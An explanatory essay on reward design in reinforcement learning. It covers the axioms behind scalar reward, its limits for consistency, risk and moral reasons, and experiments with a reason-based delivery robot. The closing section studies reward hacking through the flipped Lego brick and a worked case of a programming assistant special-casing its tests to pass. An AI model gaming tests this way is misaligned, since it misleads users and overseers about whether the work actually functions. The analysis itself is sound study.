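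Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, call this attitude "Safety First". They prove that, if the other axioms hold and continuity fails only because of the catastrophe, two numbers can represent the preference. The first is the chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the second is the ordinary reward, which is used only to break ties. No single number can represent this preference, but a large penalty for catastrophe often comes close enough. Suppose that the ordinary rewards of any two policies differ by at most 100, and that their chances of catastrophe are either equal or differ by at least one in a thousand. Any penalty above 100,000 then gives the right ranking. But if the chances can differ by arbitrarily small amounts, then for every finite penalty, some gain in ordinary reward outweighs a sufficiently small increase in risk.

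### The axiom about time

The four axioms are already enough for a reward that may depend on the entire past. Let $u(h)$ be the number that represents how good a history $h$ is. After each step, pay the agent the difference that the step has made:

$$r = u(\text{history with the new step}) - u(\text{history before it})$$

These rewards add up to the value of the final history minus the value of the empty history. The empty history has the same value for every policy, so the agent maximises its total reward by bringing about the best histories it can.

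Most reinforcement learning uses a Markov reward instead, which depends only on the present situation, the action and its immediate result. For this Bowling and colleagues need a fifth axiom, which they call temporal γ-indifference. It means that putting the same step before two futures multiplies the gap between them by a fixed factor from 0 to 1. The factor may depend on the step but not on the futures. If $t$ is the step, $A$ and $B$ are the futures, and $t \cdot A$ is $t$ followed by $A$, then

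$$u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,\big[u(A) - u(B)\big]$$

It is easy to see how a Markov reward follows. Let $B$ be the empty future, in which nothing further happens, and set its value to 0. The equation becomes

$$u(t \cdot A) = u(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(A)$$

If we call $u(t)$ the reward for step $t$, the value of a history is the reward for its first step plus the discounted value of the rest. This is how we calculated returns at the start, except that the discount may now vary from step to step. Conversely, any preference that comes from a Markov reward of this kind satisfies the four older axioms and the one about time. The theorem is therefore that a Markov reward captures a preference exactly when the preference satisfies all five axioms.

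An ordinary wish for consistency is enough to violate the fifth axiom.

### Two corridors

Suppose a delivery robot passes through two corridors in turn and can keep left or right in each. People walking towards it need to know which side it will use. Either side is acceptable as long as the robot uses the same one in both corridors, because people will walk into it if it switches.

Let a Markov reward pay $a$ for keeping left in the first corridor and $b$ for keeping right, and $c$ for keeping left in the second and $d$ for keeping right. The four policies then have these returns:

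| First corridor | Second corridor | Acceptable? | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| left | left | yes | $a + \gamma c$ |
| right | right | yes | $b + \gamma d$ |
| left | right | no | $a + \gamma d$ |
| right | left | no | $b + \gamma c$ |

The returns of the two acceptable policies add up to $a + b + \gamma(c + d)$, and so do the returns of the two unacceptable ones. If each acceptable policy earned more than each unacceptable one, the first sum would be larger than the second. So no choice of $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ separates the acceptable policies from the unacceptable ones, whatever the discount.

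The corridors are a variant of a case in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021). In that case, the agent has to take a different action in each of two situations. Swapping the names of the actions in one situation turns this into the corridor problem. The paper also includes a larger version, in which an agent on a grid may move in any direction as long as it always moves in the same one.

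The fifth axiom fails in the corridors because the first step determines which future is better. It is better for the robot to keep to the same side in the second corridor as in the first. A factor from 0 to 1 can shrink or close the gap between two futures, but it cannot reverse their order. The fact that the robot kept left in the first corridor is a reason for it to keep left in the second. A Markov reward for the second corridor cannot depend on this fact, so it cannot track this reason.

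A designer can still get acceptable behaviour from a robot that learns perfectly, because a reward of 1 each time it keeps left makes "always left" the best policy. But the same reward ranks "always right" last, below both ways of switching. If a cleaning trolley blocks the left side of the first corridor, the robot earns most by keeping right there and then switching to the left in the second. The reward was for keeping left, and the best policy was acceptable only because keeping left throughout happens to be consistent.

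Abel and colleagues also tested how common such failures are. They generated small environments, typically with four situations and three actions, and chose sets of acceptable policies at random. For nearly every kind of environment they tried, some sets had no suitable reward, and the proportion of failures grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. The failures clearly go beyond a few contrived examples, but people do not choose their goals at random, so we cannot infer from these proportions how often a goal that somebody actually has would fail.

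The same work gives designers an efficient procedure for small environments whose workings are fully known. The procedure either constructs a suitable reward or proves that none exists. The work also shows that a task may have a suitable reward in each of two environments even though no single reward suits both.

### Giving the robot a memory

The designer can resolve this counterexample by having the robot remember which side it chose. The second corridor then becomes two situations, "second corridor after keeping left" and "second corridor after keeping right". The designer can give a reward of 1 for staying on the same side and 0 for switching. Both acceptable policies now earn $\gamma$ and both unacceptable ones earn 0. The reward is still Markov, because the present situation now includes the earlier choice. According to Bowling and colleagues, Abel and others showed in 2022 that a simple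 procedure for enlarging the situation resolves this type of counterexample.

This reply seems right, but rewards based on the whole history make learning harder. A task with 20 choices between two options has more than a million possible histories. An agent that treats each one as a separate situation will rarely meet the same situation twice, so it cannot learn much about any of them. For this reason, Abel and colleagues doubt that such rewards are a reasonable target for learning. Bowling and colleagues add that an agent or observer with limited memory might be unable even to compute them.

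The robot needs to remember only one fact, but the designer has to choose which one. A designer who stores the side the robot chose, and not the colour of the walls, has already worked out that the earlier choice matters to the people in the second corridor. So memory can make it possible for a reward to respond to the reason, but the designer has to identify the reason first.

The programming assistant already has a good deal of memory, since its situation includes everything it has read, and the final check applies to the whole patch. A test could therefore reward it for using the same date format in two files, whichever format it chose. But because its situation includes so much, the assistant rarely encounters the same one twice and has to generalise from similar ones.

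If a reward can depend on the agent's whole history, any goal that satisfies the four axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern can be written as a reward to be maximised. Whether the reward hypothesis is true then depends on whether all goals satisfy these axioms, which is an old dispute about rational choice.

### Risk, and what might have happened

Silver and colleagues say that a single reward can represent cautious and adventurous attitudes to risk, and this is true for some attitudes. If the reward is the square root of the money won, a guaranteed £100 and a 50% chance of £400 both have an expected reward of 10. An agent with this reward is cautious, because it values the two equally even though the gamble pays £200 on average.

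Other attitudes do not fit. In a famous example of the economist Maurice Allais, many people prefer a certain £1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of £1 million, a 10% chance of £5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet many of them also prefer a 10% chance of £5 million to an 11% chance of £1 million. If $u$ is the value they put on each amount in millions, the first preference implies that

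$$0.11\,u(1) > 0.10\,u(5) + 0.01\,u(0)$$

The second preference implies the opposite, so no values of $u$ can represent both, and the pair violates independence. Some think the people with these preferences are making a mistake, while others think the axiom is at fault. One can also keep the axiom by counting "nothing, after turning down a certain million" as a worse outcome than just getting nothing. This resembles giving the robot a memory, since both add to the description of what happened.

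Bowling and colleagues give a case in which the agent lacks the memory it needs. The agent receives a reward of 0 or 1 at random, then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. Its designer wants a high average total but subtracts a penalty for variance, which measures how widely the totals spread. If the agent always chooses 1, its total is 1 or 2, with an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. If it always chooses the opposite of its first reward, its total is always 1 and the variance is 0. The second policy is better whenever the penalty is more than 2 points per unit of variance. But an agent that cannot remember its first reward cannot follow this policy, and no Markov reward in the original situations makes it the best one.

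Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, worked out exactly when a Markov reward can express goals that involve several objectives, attitudes to risk, or what they call modal tasks. They found that most goals in each class cannot be expressed this way. Modal tasks depend on what could happen as well as on what does. For example, we may want a programming assistant to keep it possible at every moment to restore the original files, even if nobody ever restores them. Two attempts could then involve the same commands and output, although the files were recoverable in only one of them. A designer who knew exactly how the computer worked could penalise every situation from which recovery is impossible, but on a computer with a different backup system, those penalties would apply to the wrong situations.

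*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) argues that biological drives are goals of staying within limits. Too little water kills an animal, so its thirst works more like a minimum condition to satisfy than a quantity to maximise. The paper concludes that no reward maximised in expectation can represent such a goal. This seems too strong, because a reward of 1 for staying alive and 0 for dying is a single number, and maximising its expected value means maximising the chance of survival. The conclusion is more plausible for an animal, or a designer, that regards every policy with at least a 95% chance of survival as equally good. This preference violates independence. Policies with 100% and 96% chances of survival are equally good, but if we mix each of them half and half with a policy that has a 93% chance, only the first mixture reaches 95%.

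*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) cites work by Ávila Pires and others (2025) on another goal of this type, keeping a total within a given range. The method adds a running total to the agent's state, so it too relies on a suitable memory. It belongs to a branch of reinforcement learning that uses the whole distribution of possible returns, not only their average.

### Goods that cannot be compared

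More memory does not help when completeness fails, because some options then cannot be ranked against each other. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) takes up an argument from the philosopher Ruth Chang. Happiness and justice may be impossible to compare, and so may two ordinary experiences, such as a walk on the beach and eating breakfast. Anyone who writes down a reward has to give each of them a number, and so has to rank one above the other or treat them as equally good.

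Someone can think that neither the walk nor the breakfast is better without thinking that they are equally good. Suppose we improve the breakfast slightly with fresher coffee. If the two had been equally good, the improved breakfast would now be better than the walk, but many people would still say that neither is better. Giving the walk and the original breakfast the same number can't represent this judgement, because any increase in the breakfast's number would make it larger than the walk's.

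A designer can reply that an agent has to do something, and that a reward need only respect the comparisons people do make. Abel and colleagues (2021) allow for this by letting a designer rank some pairs of policies and leave others unranked. A reward succeeds if it puts the ranked pairs in the right order, however it orders the rest. This is a good reply if the aim is acceptable behaviour. If a walk and a breakfast are both fine ways to spend the morning, an agent that always picks the walk has done nothing wrong.

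This reply is weaker if the number is supposed to represent the reasons. The reward for the walk must be higher than, lower than or equal to the reward for the breakfast, and no reason supports any of these rankings. Someone who looked only at the numbers could not tell which comparisons the designer cared about and which were there only because any two numbers can be ranked. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* therefore advises designers to learn what the axioms rule out and to stay open to other ways of describing goals.

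Chang also points out that a stick can be greater than a billiard ball only in some respect, such as length or mass. Patches must likewise be ranked in some respect, such as how good they are for the program's users or for the programmers who maintain it. Once the designer has chosen a respect, the patches may be fully comparable, but the resulting numbers do not record which one was chosen.

### One ranking, many reasons

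Abel and Ho argue that a reward of 7 means nothing on its own. If we double every reward, the 7 becomes a 14, but the ranking of policies stays the same, and so does the goal. On their view, reward numbers have meaning only through the preference they stand for, much as words have meaning through what they refer to.

A reward therefore expresses a goal when it ranks histories in the right order, and people can agree on an order for different reasons. One manager may want the delivery robot to keep to one side because she does not want anyone to get hurt. Another may care only about avoiding complaints. If every collision leads to a complaint and nothing else does, the two managers rank all histories alike and can use the same reward. A proof that this reward is correct would satisfy both managers without supporting either one's reason over the other's.

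Abel and colleagues describe another kind of inexpressible task that bears on motives. Suppose a designer wants an agent to behave well in a situation it never reaches. No reward can make an agent that would behave well there score higher than one that would not, because the two act the same way and receive the same rewards. Bowling and colleagues assume that policies with the same histories are equally good, so they do not count the designer's wish as a goal or its inexpressibility as a failure of reward.

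This assumption is reasonable for many purposes, but it removes the difference between Kant's prudent merchant, who might cheat a stranger in an empty town, and a merchant who would not. If no stranger ever comes, the two merchants have identical histories, so any reward computed from those histories is the same for both.

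## What is lost when reasons are added into one number?

A reward function can combine any number of considerations, but the learning system receives only the total as its reward signal. Information can therefore be lost even when the reward ranks every outcome correctly.

Suppose a reward function for the programming assistant scores each patch by adding up its effects on the program's users. Making a page load slightly faster adds 5 points. Letting people back into accounts that a fault had locked adds 105, and deleting their unfinished drafts subtracts 100.

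| Patch | Benefit | Harm | Reward signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| speeds up a page | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| unlocks accounts, deletes drafts | 105 | −100 | 5 |
| unlocks accounts, keeps drafts | 105 | 0 | 105 |

Training uses only the last column, so it treats the first two patches alike. Nobody could recover the benefit and harm from the 5 alone, because many pairs of numbers add up to 5.

The assistant could still learn to avoid the harm. If it also tries the third patch, it earns 105, and training will favour that patch over the second. A programmer can therefore learn a good deal about what the function counts by comparing many totals. But if she saw only the 5 for the second patch, she wouldn't know that some users had lost their work and might want it back. She also couldn't correct the number if the company began to keep backups, so that deleting drafts subtracted only 20. Someone with the separate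 entries could see that the patch should now earn 85.

The same problem arises when engineers train a language model on several rewards. If correctness, format and length each earn one point, a correct answer that fails on format and length gets the same total as a wrong answer that gets only the format right. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a model may then learn the easy parts first and get stuck there, because it produces too few correct answers to learn from.

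*AeSlides* (2026), a paper on models that design presentation slides, also points out that the reward with the widest spread can outweigh the others. Suppose correctness earns 0 or 1 and style earns up to 20. If two correct answers get 2 and 4 for style and two wrong ones get 16 and 18, the totals are 3, 5, 16 and 18. Both correct answers fall below the average of 10.5, so training makes them less likely. Engineers can put each reward on a common scale before adding, which would make correctness and style roughly cancel out here, but the model still learns from a total.

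### What kind of verdict is a reward?

Knoks and Slavkovik ask which ordinary terms of assessment could apply to a reward signal. They distinguish overall terms such as "required", which take everything relevant into account, from contributory terms such as "a reason for".

They also sort these terms into families: right and wrong, good and bad, fitting and unfitting. A response can be fitting or unfitting regardless of whether the action is right. Suppose someone must choose between buying a plane ticket and giving the money to Doctors Without Borders. That people are dying is a reason to donate, while the doctors' average height is not. A person who donates because people are dying responds fittingly. One who donates because most of the doctors have brown eyes, or to look good, does not, although the charity receives the same money.

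To apply these families to reinforcement learning, Knoks and Slavkovik first treat the reward as the agent's own interest, as textbooks often do. They arrive at the following assignment:

| Part of the system | Right or wrong | Good or bad | Fitting or unfitting | Reason for or against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| action in a situation | yes | yes | yes | no |
| policy | yes | yes | yes | no |
| reward signal | no | yes | no | yes, with difficulties |

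Taken by itself, an action is good for the agent if its reward is positive. It is right if it belongs to the best policy, so an action with a negative reward can still be right. Rewards come in degrees, but an action is either right or wrong, so a reward cannot be a judgment that the action is right. It must either measure how good the action is or represent a reason.

Their first objection to calling the reward signal a reason is that several reasons usually bear on an action, while the signal is one number. They concede that this is less worrying if an action can lead to several outcomes with different rewards, or if we treat rewards as reasons for whole policies. Their second objection, to which they give more weight, is that promises and harms provide different kinds of reason, so a reason should be more than a number that one can always add to other numbers. Reading the signal as a measure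 of goodness does not help, because a single reward can represent only one respect in which an action is good or bad. Smoking a cigarette gives immediate pleasure but is bad for one's health, and going for a run is uncomfortable but healthy.

A defender can answer the first objection by noting that the reward function may contain a separate term for every reason. This is a fair reply, but it makes the terms the candidates for being reasons, and the signal only their total. The signal is already an overall verdict that combines the considerations bearing on a step. It is contributory only in relation to the return, to which each step's reward adds. For example, a small penalty for grinding coffee counts against the plan of making coffee without settling whether the plan is a good one.

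The second objection is more fundamental, because it denies that the terms should be added at all. It succeeds if reasons behave in ways that sums cannot reproduce.

### Apologies

Someone who breaks a promise to have dinner with a friend in order to save a drowning child still feels that she owes the friend an apology. Suppose the rescue is worth 100 and breaking the promise subtracts 5, for a total of 95. A slightly less important rescue that broke no promise could also be worth 95, but nobody would owe an apology for it.

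The defender's best reply is to use memory, as the delivery robot did in the two corridors. The designer can make "has broken a promise and not yet apologised" part of the situation and give 3 points for apologising. The best policy is then to save the child and apologise afterwards. If an apology earned 6 points, an agent could gain points by breaking promises just to apologise for them. At 3 points, the agent still loses at least 2 points overall for each broken promise.

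This produces the right behaviour, but the figure of 95 contributed nothing to it. The designer had to know that a defeated reason can still leave an obligation behind, and then write a second reward for meeting it.

### Reasons that exclude other reasons

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued that some reasons, which he called exclusionary, are reasons not to act on certain other reasons. They exclude those reasons rather than outweigh them. For example, an examiner might learn that a candidate will lose her scholarship if she fails. Her need would normally be a reason to help her, but the examiner should not act on it when marking. If her need were simply given a low weight, a desperate enough candidate would pass with a bad script.

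A designer can reply by leaving the candidate's needs out of the reward for marking and including them in the reward for awarding hardship grants. *Exclusionary Reasons, Virtuous Motivation, and Legal Authority* supports this reply. It argues that exclusion has at most a small role in practical reasoning, because outweighing and disabling can explain most of what exclusion is meant to explain. A condition disables a reason if it stops the fact from being a reason at all. On this view, the examiner's role disables the candidate's need as a reason, and a weight of zero represents that exactly.

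If Raz is right, however, a single reward still leaves something out, because an exclusionary reason concerns what people act on as well as what they do. Suppose two examiners both pass a script that deserves to pass, one because of its quality and the other out of pity. Only the first has respected the exclusion of pity, but both receive the same reward for accurate marking. Pity would eventually lower the second examiner's reward if he also had to mark bad scripts by needy candidates, but the reward for this script cannot reflect his motive.

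### Facts that change sides

The philosopher Jonathan Dancy argued that a fact can count for an action in one case and against it in another. For example, a joke's startling effect may be a reason to tell it to one guest, but a reason not to tell it to a guest with a weak heart. A reward that gives "startles the guest" a fixed weight must get one of these cases wrong.

This is the easiest of the three difficulties to answer, because a reward function does not need fixed weights. Let $x$ be 1 if the joke startles the guest and 0 if it does not, and let $h$ be 1 if the guest has a weak heart and 0 otherwise. Then

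$$r = 2x - 10xh$$

gives 2 points for startling a healthy guest and −8 for startling one with a weak heart. Tucker, in *A Holist Balance Scale*, defends a similar idea about reasons in general. He treats the weight of a reason in a given case as depending on the context and on a default weight that never changes. In the formula, the default weight is 2 and the guest's heart is the context. So one can accept that context matters as much as Dancy says and still weigh reasons on a single scale.

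In practice, the designer has to find which combinations of facts need their own adjustment. Ten yes-or-no facts can combine in 1,024 ways, and any of these might need one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weighing Reasons* treats how weights add up as a separate problem from context. For example, a crack in a bridge and an engineer's warning are both reasons to close the bridge, but if the engineer gave the warning only because she saw the crack, adding the two counts the crack twice. Another correction to the formula would fix this if the designer knew where the warning came from.

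### Can any moral theory become a ranking?

There is a general argument that such corrections will always be possible. Consequentialists hold that the right action is the one with the best outcome. Other theories seem to resist this, for instance by forbidding a lie that would prevent five other people from lying. But we can rank outcomes by whatever is relevant to an action's rightness under such a theory. Douglas Portmore, in *Consequentializing moral theories* (2007), argues that this method works for every plausible theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers have mostly used it to try to keep consequentialism while avoiding the counterintuitive verdicts of utilitarianism.

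To represent the ban on lying, each person's ranking must put outcomes in which she lies below outcomes in which other people lie. A reward function can do this easily, since it takes the agent's action as an input. It can subtract 10 points for the agent's lies and nothing for anyone else's, so the agent gains nothing by lying to stop the other five. An absolute ban is harder, because it needs a penalty that no gain could outweigh, and we have seen that a finite penalty is not always enough.

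Philosophers disagree about which moral theories the recipe works for. S. A. Schroeder, in *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* (2017), notes that Campbell Brown thinks it fails for some theories, while James Dreier and others side with Portmore. Hurley, in *The Consequentializing Argument Against...Consequentializing?* (2022), argues that it fails even for Kant's ethics and Aristotle's ethics of virtue, because either the ranking leaves out something relevant under these theories, so that the verdicts differ, or it includes everything and is no longer a substantive form of consequentialism. A designer need not care whether her reward function counts as consequentialist, so the second possibility is not a problem for her. The first is a problem if the missing feature is one that no reward could be made to depend on, such as a motive that never shows in behaviour.

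But if Portmore is right and the resulting ranking satisfies the axioms for scalar reward, the reward would match the original theory's verdict on every action. Schroeder thinks the more important question is whether we should recast a theory, even if we can.

Matching verdicts are enough if all we want is the right behaviour, but the explanations still differ. In the original theory, she may not lie to stop the other five because she would be lying. The recast theory adds a step, in which her lie makes the outcome rank too low and the low rank is why she may not lie. The recipe puts the reasons into the rule that produces the ranking, and we can't tell what they are from an outcome's place in it. Similarly, a reward function can contain reasons that are missing from the reward signal.

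The difference also matters when we have only a ranked list of outcomes and meet one that is not on it, because we have to go back to the considerations behind the list to decide where the new outcome belongs. Knoks and Slavkovik therefore favour systems that can explain their overall verdicts by contributory reasons, and they find "it maximised the reward" uninformative as a justification.

### Rewards with several entries

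Delaying the addition preserves more of this information. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reply to the claim that maximising a single reward could produce general intelligence. They propose giving the agent a vector, a list with a separate number for each objective. With benefit first and harm second, the three patches would earn (5, 0), (105, −100) and (105, 0), so the agent could tell the first two apart.

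Vamplew and colleagues point out that a weighted sum can miss some good compromises whatever the weights. Suppose patch A scores 10 for speed and 0 for readability, patch B scores 0 and 10, and patch C scores 4 and 4. If speed has weight $w$ and readability has weight $1-w$, the totals are

$$A = 10w, \qquad B = 10(1-w), \qquad C = 4$$

Whatever the weights, either A or B scores at least 5, so C never has the highest score. But a team that cannot accept a complete failure on either criterion would choose C.

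A defender of scalar reward can reply that only weighted sums have this fault. If the reward is the lower of the two scores, C earns 4 and the others earn nothing. This works for a single patch, but taking the lower score at each step can miss a balance that builds up over several steps. An agent that scores (10, 0) and then (0, 10) earns nothing, because its lower score is 0 each time, even though its total is a balanced (10, 10). To reward that balance, the designer has to keep running totals or wait until the end to calculate the reward.

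Separate entries also help when priorities change. An agent can learn what each course of action does for every objective, including those that currently count for little. Vamplew and colleagues suggest that it should work out a set of policies for different priorities, then use the one that fits the current ones. People would review what happened and change the priorities, or add an objective they had overlooked. After a mistake, the agent could report which trade-off it had made and what would have happened under another one.

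In one thought experiment, a parrot gets loose in an automated factory whose control system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against human safety, damage to products and lost production. Because the system estimates each of these separately, it can detect that it has no information about which trade-off people would want. It might then ask somebody or shut down safely. If the parrot flew straight into the production line, the system would have to act at once and report its decision for review.

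A vector only postpones the problem of combining reasons, because the agent still needs some rule for trade-offs when it chooses. Knoks and Slavkovik examine a design by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues that ranks its values in a strict order. The agent first does as well as it can on the top value, then on the second, and so on. Knoks and Slavkovik welcome the separate rewards, which leave room for different kinds of moral reason, but they object to the fixed order. A child's welfare matters more than a dinner promise when the child is drowning, but in other situations a promise might matter more. Dancy's point about context therefore counts against this vector design, even though a single reward with the right formula can accommodate that point.

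They also object that the design includes the agent's own achievement among its ethical values. If achievement ranks above some moral value, the agent will sometimes sacrifice that value for its own success.

### A delivery robot that uses reasons

In *Acting for the Right Reasons*, Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024) keep reinforcement learning for skills such as finding a route, but use a separate set of rules to decide what the agent is morally obliged to do. Dargasz (2025) built and tested a first version of this design in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*.

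The test takes place on a small grid with two shores joined by a narrow bridge. A simulated robot has to deliver a package from the northern shore to the southern one. People wander around, and some fall into the water, where they will drown unless the robot pulls them out. If the robot moves onto a part of the bridge where somebody is standing, it may push that person in.

The rules follow a logic developed by the philosopher John Horty, in which a rule can hold by default and still lose to a more important one. The robot's theory of reasons has two of them:

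$$\delta_1:\ \text{person on the bridge} \rightarrow \text{do not push them in}$$

$$\delta_2:\ \text{person in the water} \rightarrow \text{rescue them}$$

It also has a priority, $\delta_1 < \delta_2$, which means that rescuing wins if the two conflict. At each moment the robot goes through the following steps:

1. It receives a list of the morally relevant facts, such as that one person is on the bridge and another is in the water.
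2. It finds the rules that these facts trigger, and checks whether any single next move would comply with all of them.
3. It looks for a set of rules it can consistently follow. A rule belongs in the set if the facts trigger it, no conclusion already in the set contradicts it, and no conflicting rule of higher priority defeats it.
4. If the set requires a rescue, a network that has learned to rescue people takes control. If it contains only the ban on pushing, a filter removes dangerous moves and the robot chooses the best remaining move for its delivery.

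If somebody on the bridge is blocking the way to a drowning person, both rules are triggered but no move complies with both. The second rule defeats the first, so the robot goes ahead and may push whoever is blocking it into the water. If the robot had not yet learned a priority between the rules, either rule alone would form an acceptable set, and it would choose between the two sets at random.

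The robot learns its rules from a "moral judge" that watches what it does. When the robot violates an obligation, the judge states the obligation and the fact that grounds it. If the robot ignores a drowning person, for example, the judge tells it that it should have attempted a rescue because somebody was in the water. The robot adds this rule if it is new and ranks it above the rules it had just followed. A reward of −1 would not specify what the robot did wrong or why.

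In Dargasz's experiments, the judge was a program with the rules and their priority written in, and the environment supplied the list of relevant facts. So the robot learned to reproduce a theory the designer already had, and did not discover any reasons itself. Dargasz hopes that people, perhaps including ethicists, will eventually act as judges, and accepts that somebody must then decide who has the authority to do so. Baum and colleagues distinguish actions justified by the reasons an agent has from actions justified by the reasons there are. If the judge taught bad rules, the robot's actions could be justified in the first way but not the second.

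### What happened on the bridge

After training, Dargasz ran the robot 1,000 times. It always delivered its package. Somebody ended up in the water in 631 runs, and the robot rescued them every time. The two rules conflicted in 44 runs, and each time the robot pushed someone off the bridge on its way to the rescue.

For comparison, Dargasz trained another agent by an earlier method of Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, which combines delivery, rescue and pushing into one reward. An algorithm calculates how much weight the moral part needs for the best policy always to put it first. The weight was 0.53 when the agent always started in the same corner, but 3.56 when it could start anywhere, because it might then be one step from its destination when someone needed help. The weight measures how much reward it takes to make the agent turn back. It can hardly measure how much a life matters compared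 with a package, since that does not depend on where the agent starts.

This rival also delivered every package, pushed nobody, and carried out rescues in all 874 runs in which somebody fell in. The figure was 874 rather than 631 because one person always fell in at the same place, and the rival had learned to go there and wait. The rule-following robot often finished its delivery, which ended the run, before the fall happened. The difference therefore does not mean that the rival was better at rescuing.

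The difference on the bridge is more revealing. The rival had time to let the person on the bridge move on and still reach the one in the water, so it waited one step and both people stayed safe. The rule-following robot could have waited too, but its rules did not take the available time into account.

Dargasz defends the robot on the grounds that the judge did not know how long a person could stay afloat. The rival had learned the timing of one artificial world, which might be dangerously wrong elsewhere. This is a reasonable worry about using the rival in the real world, but having time to wait is surely relevant to whether one may push somebody off a bridge. An agent that knew it had time would have a strong reason to wait. Dargasz accepts that the robot is limited because it neglects consequences and their probabilities.

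Dargasz showed this limitation more clearly in further tests that placed the robot directly in the dilemma and made the outcomes uncertain. A collision had a 50% chance of pushing the person in, and anybody in the water had a 10% chance of drowning at each step. In 1,000 runs the robot pushed 456 people in and completed 761 rescues in time. When the chance of drowning rose to 30%, it completed only 413 rescues but still pushed 450 people in, because it followed the same priority throughout. A fixed priority makes the robot predictable, since a trivial change in the odds cannot reverse its choice, but it also prevents the robot from responding to a large change. Dargasz could not compare these results with the rival's method, which does not work in uncertain environments.

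Horty's logic allows priorities that depend on reasons, which would make the robot more sensitive to context. The logic's treatment of defeated reasons is already more promising than a sum, because when the robot pushes somebody in, its record still includes the reason not to. The rescue rule also applies at once to the person it pushed. The robot has no rule about apologising, but a designer could use this record to add one.

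*Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (2026), which presents a later architecture based on the same logic, counts such records as explicit justifications because they show which considerations the system weighed and how it balanced them. The records do seem to justify the system's choice between rules, but it is less clear that they justify what it then does, because the robot's skills still come from rewards.

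The rescue network, for instance, earned its reward when nobody remained in the water. The judge expected the robot to help whoever had fallen in first, but the network learned to start with the nearest person. When Dargasz moved the place where people fell in, the robot kept heading for the old place and completed only 99 rescues in the 396 runs when somebody fell in. Replacing the rescue network was enough to fix this. The rival also failed the same test, with rescues in 61 of 791 runs, and needed new weights and complete retraining.

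Another test had two bridges, with a person standing permanently on one of them. Dargasz trained the robot with the person on the left bridge, then moved the person to the right one. Over 1,000 runs, the robot pushed the person into the water 438 times without detecting any conflict between its obligations. The rule against pushing people had not changed. But the network that was supposed to recognise dangerous moves had been trained only with somebody on the left bridge, so it failed to recognise the danger when the robot walked into the person on the right.

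## Why do trained systems exploit the rewards they are given?

Dargasz's robot had learned to avoid a place instead of a danger. Designers often knowingly make a similar substitution when they choose a proxy reward, because they can measure the proxy. A computer can run a set of tests on a software patch in minutes, but it may take months to find out whether the patch has helped users.

Substituting the proxy for the purpose does no harm as long as actions that score well also serve the purpose. But the designer has only seen this hold for ordinary behaviour, and training changes behaviour. If some action scores well without serving the purpose, and the system happens to try it, training will favour it over actions that serve the purpose but score lower. An action too rare to show up in the designer's data can therefore become the system's normal behaviour.

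### The upside-down brick

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017), a simulated robotic arm had to pick up a Lego brick and stack it on another. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues used one result as an example in their article *Specification gaming* (2020). They had collected about 60 cases of systems that met the literal specification of a task without achieving what the designer intended.

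Stacking is hard to learn if only the final result earns a reward, so the arm also received a shaping reward, a reward for progress along the way. *Specification gaming* describes it as a reward for the height of the red brick's bottom face. Krakovna corrected this in a reply to a reader, explaining that the arm earned a fixed bonus for grasping the brick while its bottom face was more than 3 centimetres up. The arm turned the brick over, which put the bottom face on top, and collected the bonus without stacking anything.

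As long as a brick is upright, a high bottom face means that something has lifted it. The designers did not need to consider other positions until the arm put the brick in one. Krakovna and colleagues suggest that a fuller specification would also require the top face to be above the bottom face and the two bricks to line up. They attribute the failure to the specification, not the learning algorithm, which is meant to find ways of earning reward. They also warn that a better algorithm may find an intricate solution that a poorer one would miss. A reward that worked well with a weak system can therefore fail with a stronger one.

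### Three repairs and two rankings

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the problem. They compare a proxy reward with the true reward, which measures what the designer actually wants. The proxy is hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy return while lowering the true return. In symbols, there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

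$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') > J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi') < J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$$

where $J$ is the expected return.

Suppose the programming assistant can read its ten tests, and its reward is the fraction of them that its patch passes. The designer wants the program to work in as many of its actual uses as possible. The assistant has three policies available: make an honest but partial repair, make a better repair, or special-case the tests, which means writing code that gives the right answers to those tests but leaves the fault in place.

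| Policy | Tests passed | Uses served |
|---|---|---|
| partial repair | 8 of 10 | 80% |
| better repair | 9 of 10 | 90% |
| special-casing | 10 of 10 | 10% |

The tests rank special-casing first, the better repair second and the partial repair third, but the true ranking is better repair, partial repair, special-casing. Moving from the partial repair to the better one is harmless because it raises both the test score and the share of uses served. The proxy is hackable because moving from the better repair to special-casing raises the test score from 9 to 10 but cuts the uses served from 90% to 10%. A designer who had seen only honest repairs would have had no warning of this, because among those repairs each extra test passed comes with another 10% of uses served.

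Special-casing can start out rare and become common under the training rule described earlier, which credits each attempt with its reward minus the average reward of the others. Suppose eight attempts at a fault consist of four partial repairs, three better ones and one special-cased patch. The credits are about −0.07 for each partial repair, +0.04 for each better repair and +0.16 for the special-cased patch. Training still encourages better repairs, but it encourages special-casing more. If a later batch has four better repairs and four special-cased patches, the better repairs get about −0.06 each and the special-cased patches +0.06, so training now makes better repairs less likely. Between the two batches, the average test score rises from 86% to 95%, while the share of uses served falls from 75% to 50%.

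A pass-or-fail reward would be worse here. Both honest repairs fail at least one test, so they would earn 0, and only special-casing would earn any reward.

### Why almost no proxy is safe

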